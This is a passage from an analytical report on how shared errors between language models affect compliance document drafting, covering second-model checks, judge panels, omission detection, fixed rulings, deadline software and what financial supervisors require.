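The 60% and 9.6% results can both be true because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched. Tan and colleagues started from questions that the first model got wrong, including those the second got right, and counted an overlap only if the second model repeated the error consistently. If Llama had been wrong on 16% of the questions Qwen got wrong, and had given the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap would have been 9.6%. The formats also differ, since multiple-choice questions offer only a few ways to be wrong. In addition,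 the 9.6% describes one pair of models, in which the second was five times as large as the first.

What an institution needs to know is how many of the first model's errors surface as disagreement. Let *a* be the probability that the second model is wrong when the first is wrong, and *b* the probability that their wrong answers match when both are wrong. The two models disagree on a share 1 − *ab* of the first model's errors. Suppose the second model errs on half of the first's errors and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Out of 100 errors by the first model:

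| Second model | Errors | Visible as disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | Yes |
| Wrong in a different way | 20 | Yes |
| Wrong in the same way | 30 | No |

So 70% of the errors surface. If the wrong answers matched 87% of the time, the average in the test on Colombian law, 57% would surface.

Many rules have only one tempting misreading. For instance, a model that gets the invented institution's deadline wrong will almost certainly count from the ticket. Then *b* is close to 1, and the second model will reveal only the 50% of misreadings that it avoids.

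These percentages apply across different misreadings, not across the 400 contractor reports that share one. The second model will disagree with nearly all 400 if it reads the deadline rule correctly, and agree with all of them if it shares the misreading. Comparing the two models on a few contractor cases would therefore show almost as much about this rule as comparing them on every report.

Agreement between the models is some evidence that they read the rule correctly, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each model misreads one rule in ten and their errors overlap as in the table. If they agree on a contractor case, the chance that the drafting model misread the rule drops from 10% to 3.4%. If their errors were independent, it would drop to 0.7%.

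This assumes that the second model works from separate material. If both models receive the same outdated passage, *a* and *b* could both be close to 1, and the check would reveal almost nothing. Even a very good checking model may follow a bad rule library, as GPT-5.5 did with old medical guidance. The second model should therefore get the regulation itself and the original case file, rather than the drafting model's summary of that file.

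### Hard questions or similar models?

The 60% may partly reflect hard questions, as Jo and colleagues object. To allow for difficulty, they give each model *j* an ability θ_j and estimate the chance that it answers item *i* correctly as

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability, *d*_i is higher for easier items, and *a*_i measures how strongly item *i* separates strong models from weak ones. Only agreement beyond this prediction counts as excess correlation.

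The drop in correlation doesn't prove the models are independent, because the method infers how hard each question is from the same models' answers. Like OpenAI's models, forty random forests (programs that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year) showed no excess correlation until Jo and colleagues added other types of program.

Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models on the leaderboard behind the 60% figure are independent or too similar for the method to detect their similarity. The other leaderboard includes many models from smaller developers. There, they found clusters that matched the models' origins better than their subject strengths, and concluded that some of the correlation is real.

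If both models choose the ticket date, the second won't catch the first's error, whether the rule is badly worded or the models learned from similar text. An institution can therefore estimate how many errors the second model will miss without knowing the cause, but it needs to know the cause to decide what to do next. If similar training is the cause, a less closely related model or a human reader might catch the error. If the rule is hard for everyone, the institution needs someone to clarify it.

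One way to separate the effect of question difficulty from the effect of similarity between models is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) used questions that had 100 human answers each, and treated a question as hard if people disagreed on it. The average error correlation among nine models was 0.39. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the correlation dropped to 0.06. This is good evidence that the models share errors for reasons other than difficulty for people. But a question can be easy for people and hard for every model, and this test would count the resulting shared errors as similarity between the models.

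### Panels of judges

Adding more models may catch few of the errors that a second one misses. Kohli's nine models, from seven companies, judged whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes by the formula for the effective number. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

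Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 questions, 9.1% of their answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation and reduced the effective number of independent models to 1.94. Kohli also tried weighting the models by accuracy and estimating their error rates statistically, but neither method closed more than about a tenth of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

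Human panels did better by the same measure: ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave.

Kohli's results only weakly support the idea that a second model is a safer choice if it comes from a different company. Two models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

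The contrast was larger in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). A team at Amazon used seven models from different companies, each with three prompts, to check attributes of 12,726 products, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The error correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. The 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes.

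Those correlations give a rough idea of what each kind of second model would catch. Suppose that both models misread 10% of rules. The formula for two documents then gives the chance that the second errs where the first does:

| Second model | Errs on the first's errors | Errors that surface if wrong answers match 60% of the time | Errors that surface if there is only one wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
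| Independent | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Another company's (ρ = 0.34) | 41% | 76% | 59% |
| Same model, new prompt (ρ = 0.53) | 58% | 65% | 42% |

The correlations for product descriptions may not hold for regulations, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the exact percentages. Checking with the same model and a new prompt is better than not checking, and it could be much better if the old prompt caused the misreading. But another company's model would probably find more errors.

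In Scarinci and colleagues' study, unlike Kohli's, the panel did better than its best member, by 95.2% to 92.1%. Their task was more objective, which may have helped. The scoring also favored the panel, because the researchers accepted a product's original label as correct whenever the panel agreed with it. An expert later audited 400 of these agreed labels and overturned 12. None of the 12 was among the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. By the rule of three, finding no errors in those 100 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% for unanimous labels.

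### What the draft leaves out

A judge that reads a draft can compare each statement with the source, but if the draft omits a fact, there is no statement to compare. Fox and colleagues tested whether this matters and published the results in August 2026, in the companion paper to their census of medical scribes.

Researchers took clinical notes that closely matched their transcripts and made a copy of each with one error. The main results used 202 pairs in which the error was an added or altered fact and 293 in which it was an omission. The researchers then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the original, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

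A judge that can detect a difference between two copies may still be useless in practice, because an institution has only one version of each report. When the judges were given single notes, no design reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than perfect notes. Fox and colleagues tried different wording, several votes and automatic prompt optimisation, but these mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged without making it better at telling good notes from bad ones.

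The method that worked was to have the checker list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This replaces one open question, whether anything is missing, with many closed ones. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this one fact at a time. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the perfect ones. Separately, the optimisation software produced a prompt that carries out the same procedure in a single request, and it flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. Both still missed most omissions, but the pipeline at least identifies the missing fact, so a reviewer knows what to look up.

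A physician who co-wrote the paper reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge had reached opposite conclusions, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the physician was not independent.

Listing the facts seems easier than deciding which ones matter. While building their test, Fox and colleagues wrote consultations and had a model extract the facts. It recovered 646 of the 650 they had put in, not counting three consultations that failed a quality check. But when two advanced models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed barely more often than chance until the researchers gave them written criteria. Judging importance may be easier in compliance documents, because the law often lists what a document must contain.

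For the invented institution, the procedure could expose the wrong start date even if the second model shares the misreading. A list of facts from the case file might include "a contractor noticed the problem on 11 March". If the report never mentions this, the check flags the omission, and a person can ask whether the date affects the deadline. But the check fails if the second model leaves the contractor's message off its list, which it might do if it treats only the ticket as relevant.

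The procedure also fails when the draft mentions the fact somewhere else. In Fox and colleagues' clinical notes, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When they removed only one mention of a repeated fact, both methods usually missed the change. A report could likewise mention the contractor's discovery in its opening summary but still count the deadline from the ticket, and the check would pass because the discovery is mentioned. To catch this error, the institution would also have to compare the calculated date.

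### False alarms and disputed cases

A checker with a low rate of false alarms can still produce mostly false alarms, because most reports are correct. Suppose the institution's drafting model has misread the deadline rule, and its checker performs as it did on the clinical notes. It would flag this many of the 10,000 reports:

| Method | Wrong reports flagged (of 400) | Correct reports flagged (of 9,600) | Share of flags that are right |
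|---|---|---|---|
| One fact at a time | 98 | 259 | 28% |
| Single request | 148 | 595 | 20% |

At 4.5 minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 27 hours to check the first method's flags and 56 hours to check the second's. After a few dozen false alarms, the reviewer may well stop reading carefully, as the physicians seem to have done after many correct drafts.

The flags are more useful in groups. With the single request, 37% of contractor reports would carry a flag, compared with 6% of the rest. A manager who sorted the flags by type of case would notice this difference even though four flags in five are false. These rates may not carry over. Fox and colleagues had to recalibrate their methods for notes from commercial scribes because the thresholds from the test didn't work. An institution would need some of its own reports with known errors to set a threshold.

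A second model can also mislead an institution that uses it to estimate an error rate. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company. The method also understated the accuracy of more accurate models, because some of their correct answers were marked wrong. If a bank upgraded its drafting model but kept an older one as the checker, the checker could flag more passages even as the drafts improved.

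When two models disagree, the institution can't assume the second one is right. In the worked case with 10% error rates, the models would disagree on 12 rules in every 100. The second model would be right on 5 of these, the drafting model on 5, and neither on 2. Scarinci and colleagues' results are broadly similar. Their panel contradicted the original label on 1,416 products, and an expert decided each case. The published counts imply that the panel was right in 786 cases (56%), the original label in 470 (33%) and neither in 160 (11%).

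A third model could break the tie, but it is likely to share errors with the other two. Sending hard cases to a more powerful model isn't reliable either. Ding simulated a system that passed a question to a more powerful model whenever a cheaper model's answers varied. The system was right at most 36% of the time, while a mid-sized model that answered every question was right 40% of the time. The most powerful model in the simulation, GPT-4.1, was more consistent than the mid-sized one but no more accurate.

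The person who settles a dispute should therefore read the regulation, and should not have learned the rule from the guide used in the prompt. This need not take long, because the disputes about one rule have the same answer. If the second model flags all 400 contractor reports, someone has to decide only once whether a contractor's knowledge starts the deadline. If the institution instead sent each dispute to whoever signed the report, 50 people would each answer the same question eight times, and some would probably agree with the draft.

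## What can an institution change, and what does it cost?

The most useful change is probably to have people decide in advance how to interpret disputed rules, rather than leaving that to the drafting model. Ordinary software can calculate the dates. Adding a second drafting model helps less than one might expect, because it introduces its own errors.

### The case for one model

Using one drafting model gives an institution uniform documents and a single place to correct an interpretation. It may also produce fewer errors in total. Whether these benefits outweigh the larger worst case, in which many reports are wrong at once, depends on how the harm grows with the number of wrong reports. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar point about farms that take advice from the same model, where the harm depends on how their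 losses combine.

If every wrong report costs the same, the invented institution should use the model whenever it is less likely than the institution's 50 authors to misread a rule. If the penalty is instead proportional to the square of the number of wrong reports, as in the earlier example, the authors cost an average of €1,888 a year. A model that misreads the rule with probability *p* costs an average of €160,000 × *p*, so it costs less than the authors only if *p* is below 1.2%, even though each author's error rate is 10%. If some rules are harder than others and the authors' errors overlap, *p* only has to be below 3.7%.

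These figures assume that nobody notices the misreading all year. If someone finds and corrects it after a month, only about 33 reports are wrong, and the average penalty falls to €111 even if the model is as likely as a human author to misread the rule. The two arrangements cost the same if the misreading takes just over four months to find. So even with a steep penalty, one model is the better choice for an institution that reliably finds misreadings before then. This comparison slightly favors the model, since someone could check people's work too, but that would mean reading at least one contractor report by each of the 50 people, while a few reports are enough to check the model.

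### Deciding a rule once

Experts often disagree about whether a document shows compliance. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had legal experts rate 120 invented extracts from technical documentation for compliance with the EU's AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three experts rated each extract. Their agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one credit-scoring case, two experts gave a 5 and the third gave a 1. Much of the disagreement came from one expert who tended to score low and another who tended to score high. Without these two, agreement rose to 0.786.

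An institution that uses one drafting model will apply one reading of each rule anyway, so it might as well choose that reading deliberately. It can record its choice as a ruling that gives the question, the answer, the reason and the dates between which the ruling applies. For the invented rule, the answer might be "Count from the earliest date on which any employee or contractor knew of the incident." The drafting model receives the ruling with every case, so it no longer has to infer what the regulation means.

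This mainly prevents errors of scope and condition. Telling the model in general terms to be careful is a poor substitute. In Marino and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o rated the extracts more leniently than the experts did. Asking it to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced the leniency but made its ratings worse on the other three measures of agreement. Another model, o3 mini, was even more lenient, scoring above the experts' median on 54.2% of the extracts and below it on only 1.7%. Both models are old, but any model with this bias would repeatedly describe doubtful systems as compliant. A ruling on the disputed point seems more likely to help, though Marino and colleagues did not test one.

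Every report then depends on the ruling. If one person writes it and has a 10% chance of misreading the regulation, the institution still has a 10% chance of 400 wrong reports. Asking three people who learned the rule separately reduces that risk, but how much depends on what the institution does when they disagree. Suppose again that one rule in five is misread by 42% of people and each of the others by 2%. A majority of the three will be wrong about 7.7% of the time. If the institution instead accepts only unanimous answers and sends the rest to the regulator or an outside lawyer, a wrong ruling gets through about 1.5% of the time, assuming the outside advice is correct. About one rule in five would need that advice.

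Someone also has to keep the rulings up to date. Models given an outdated passage often followed it even when they could state the current rule without it, and an outdated ruling could easily have the same effect.

### Leaving the arithmetic to software

Ordinary software with fixed rules can calculate deadlines, compare amounts with a threshold and convert units. For a suspicious activity report, it can check whether the transactions reach $5,000 and count 30 days from a given date. It can't decide whether the transactions are suspicious or what counts as "initial detection".

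In the invented institution, the drafting model could fill in two fields, the date anyone first noticed the incident and the date of the ticket. The software would then set the deadline three days after the earlier date. For the incident that a contractor noticed on 11 March, the deadline would be 14 March, regardless of how the narrative describes the ticket.

Fixed code is especially useful against rare errors that sampling would probably miss. For example, code that converts times correctly would prevent the wrong dates for incidents discovered in the overseas office, where it is already the next day.

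The institution has to pay someone to write, test and maintain the code that calculates deadlines. If the programmer misunderstands the rule and uses the ticket field, all 400 contractor reports will be wrong, much as the Robodebt formula miscalculated debts for people with uneven incomes. But testing the code on one contractor case would expose the mistake, and the result stays valid until someone changes the code. The drafting model still has to find the dates. If it puts the ticket date in both fields, the code will calculate the wrong deadline even though its arithmetic is correct.

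### Dividing the cases between two models

Suppose the institution randomly assigns each incident to one of two drafting models, and each model writes 200 of the contractor reports. Each model has a 10% chance of misreading the deadline rule. In the last column, their errors have a correlation of 0.34, the figure for different models checking product descriptions at Amazon.

| | One model | Two models, independent | Two models, ρ = 0.34 |
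|---|---|---|---|
| Average number wrong | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation | 120 | 85 | 98 |
| Chance of none wrong | 90% | 81% | 84% |
| Chance of 200 wrong | none | 18% | 12% |
| Chance of all 400 wrong | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Average penalty if it is the square of the number wrong | €16,000 | €8,800 | about €11,200 |

Dividing the work among several models makes the worst case less likely, but it doesn't reduce the average number of wrong reports. It also makes a year with at least some wrong reports more likely. The fertilizer paper notes the same limit for farms, where using several models can reduce the losses from shared errors, but each farm is still affected by the error of the one model it uses.

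The second model is often worse than the first, since an institution usually picks the better one first. If the second model has a 20% chance of misreading the rule, the average number of wrong reports rises from 40 to 60. Even if the penalty grows with the square of the number of wrong reports and the models' errors are independent, dividing the work isn't worthwhile when the second model misreads more than a quarter of rules.

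Dividing the cases between two models limits the damage only if both receive cases with the same trigger. If one model gets all the contractor cases because it handles them better, a misreading by that model makes all 400 wrong again. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025) found such differences in ability when models checked passages of financial reports against accounting rules. Llama-2 70B was best at finding passages that did not comply, while GPT-4 did best in most other situations. Newer models have replaced both, but similar differences may well persist.

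When only one model misreads the rule, half of the contractor reports count from the discovery and half from the ticket. A regulator may object to this, and a customer or patient could reasonably ask why two similar cases led to different records. The inconsistency is also useful because the institution can compare the two models' reports. If contractors notice incidents an average of three days before the ticket, the reports that count from the ticket will show notification times that are three days shorter on average.

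An institution that can afford two models would usually do better to have both work out the start date for the same contractor cases. If the models disagree, someone can settle the rule before any report goes out. Dividing the cases between the models would leave 200 wrong reports in the file until someone noticed the pattern.

### Training models that fail on different cases

Some researchers are trying to produce models whose errors don't coincide. *Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer with a single set of training data can train several accurate classifiers that rarely all fail on the same case. It doesn't show how to train a new model to avoid an existing model's errors, which is what an institution that already has a drafting model would most want.

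The answer depends on why the classifiers fail. Training usually involves some randomness, such as the order of the examples, and a classifier may be wrong about a case because of an unlucky draw. Repeating the training with fresh randomness then helps. Let *q* be the probability that one trained classifier gets a case wrong, which must be below one half. Let *r* measure instability, the chance that a classifier's answer on a case changes when the developer draws new training data but keeps the randomness of the training fixed. For at least a share 1 − √*r* of possible training sets, the probability that *k* classifiers all get the case wrong is at most

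$$(2q+\sqrt{r})^k$$

If *q* is 5% and *r* is 1%, then for at least 90% of training sets, three classifiers trained on the same set all fail together at most 0.8% of the time. Three classifiers trained on separate data would all fail together only about 0.01% of the time, so repeated training on the same data provides only part of the benefit of independence. It also requires a lot of data, because the amount needed grows at least roughly with 1/*r*². According to the paper, collecting separate data for each classifier is usually more practical, unless the developer needs stability for another reason.

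Training more classifiers on the same data doesn't help if the data are missing something. Suppose a developer trains classifiers on 1,000 old case files, and on average one case in 1,000 involves the overseas office. There is a 37% chance that the training set contains no such case. If it contains none, all the classifiers may fail on cases from that office.

The results are proofs about classifiers that choose between two answers, and they assume each case has one correct answer. The paper leaves generated text to future work. It also shows why the method would be hard to apply to language models. If two classifiers build on the same pretrained model, and that model has a 10% chance of a blind spot that makes both fail, they fail together 10% of the time. With separately trained base models, the figure would be 1%. Most institutions can't train their own base models, so they would inherit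 any blind spots their suppliers' models share.

An institution could still split its training data for simpler tasks, such as training software to flag cases that involve a contractor. Two classifiers trained on separate halves of the labelled cases can both miss the same contractor less often than one classifier trained on all the cases would miss it.

### What a look-back needs

A look-back is a search of filed documents for every instance of an error discovered after filing. To do one efficiently, the institution needs a record of how it produced each document: the model version, the prompt and template, the passages and earlier documents the system retrieved, any rulings it applied, and the person who signed.

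Suppose an outdated passage was in the rule library from July to September. The institution drafted about 2,500 reports then, roughly 100 of them about contractor cases. If it recorded which passages went into each draft, a reviewer can read the affected contractor reports in about 7.5 hours, at 4.5 minutes each. Without records, the reviewer can't rule out the rest of the year's reports, and reading all 10,000 would take 750 hours.

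The records about the model only narrow the search. The institution also has to find the cases with the trigger, which the reports may not reveal. The simplest solution is for the institution to store who first noticed the incident, and when, as separate fields when it opens a case. The software that calculates the deadline can use the same fields. Without these fields, the institution has to search emails and contractors' invoices, or have a second model extract the facts from every case file.

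The institution should keep the model's draft as well as the signed version. Comparing the two would show which reports the signers corrected and which signers understood the rule. The supplier may also withdraw an old model, and then nobody can rerun it to find out what it would have written.

Storing the logs is probably cheap compared with protecting them. They contain the same confidential information as the case files, and a log of suspicious activity reports would reveal that those reports exist, which customers must never learn.

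### Correcting and refiling

The institution should first correct the source of the error, including any stored reports that the drafting model uses as examples. Otherwise it will add about eight more incorrect contractor reports a week while it searches for the old ones.

The institution then has to establish the correct facts for each affected report. If signers caught a third of the 400 errors, about 267 remain. Finding out when a contractor first noticed an incident might take half an hour per report, so the whole task would take over 130 hours. The drafting model can rewrite the reports afterwards, but someone should check a few before the institution sends them all. A mistake in the new ruling would put a second error into the same 267 reports, and the regulator would have even less reason to trust the next correction.

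How an institution corrects an error depends on the document. A bank can correct or amend an earlier suspicious activity report through FinCEN's filing system. In a medical record, clinicians normally add a dated correction and keep the original, because a colleague may already have acted on it. An auditor may have to warn everyone who relied on the report. Correcting the documents doesn't undo decisions people made by relying on them, and some of the corrected dates will show that the institution notified the regulator late.

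### What supervisors require

No financial supervisor seems to have addressed correlated drafting errors directly, though supervisors' rules and guidance cover related problems such as model accuracy, human review and dependence on suppliers. This may change. Six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes that banking regulators are stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

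The main US guidance on how banks should manage their models does not cover language models. In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The bulletin also excludes simple software with fixed rules, so it covers neither a drafting model nor the code that calculates its deadlines. The regulators withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance at the same time, and said they would ask for information about banks' use of AI.

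The new guidance contains no enforceable standards, so a bank can't break it. But supervisors may criticise a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law, as KPMG (2026) explains. If a bank's drafting model miscounts the 30 days allowed for filing a suspicious activity report, the bank would still be responsible for filing late.

In November, OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners that does cover generative AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with a presidential order. The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the possible consequences of a failure. It gives the example that a simple program authorised to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model used only for internal drafting. This is sensible for a single document, but an examiner could conclude that a drafting model is low-risk without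 considering that it writes every report. (OCC staff prepared the framework itself with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.)

Parts of the OCC's framework could apply to shared errors. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may match human review to the volume of work, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A bank could reasonably treat the same misreading in 400 reports as such an event. But the framework creates no new requirements, so looking only at the average error rate would not break any rule.

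According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own examination guide in September. The guide contains questions for examiners, lists of documents and risk tiers.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, publishes an annual report on what its examiners will look at. The 2026 report has a separate section on generative AI. FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use, according to DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025). It also suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used, which would give them much of what they need for a look-back. The report creates no new rules, but in it FINRA warns that a failure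 at an important supplier could affect many firms at once (GRC Report, *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk, & Market Integrity*). In its 2027 report, FINRA wants firms to tighten their AI controls further (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

Some advice to firms may make shared errors more likely. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) recommends that firms consider giving staff approved AI tools to reduce inconsistent or unsupervised use. An approved tool is easier to supervise than tools employees find themselves, but if everyone uses it, they also share its misreadings.

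The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, mainly addresses the risk that a technology supplier will fail or have an outage. Banks must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and, before signing a contract for an important function, consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. A drafting model can misread a rule without any interruption in service, so a bank could meet these requirements in full and still file 400 wrong reports.

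The Monetary Authority of Singapore came closer in guidelines it proposed in November 2025. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. A bank that drafts every report with one model should presumably rate its reliance as high, even if a person signs each report. But the rating would not show which rules the model misreads, or how many of the bank's reports depend on them.
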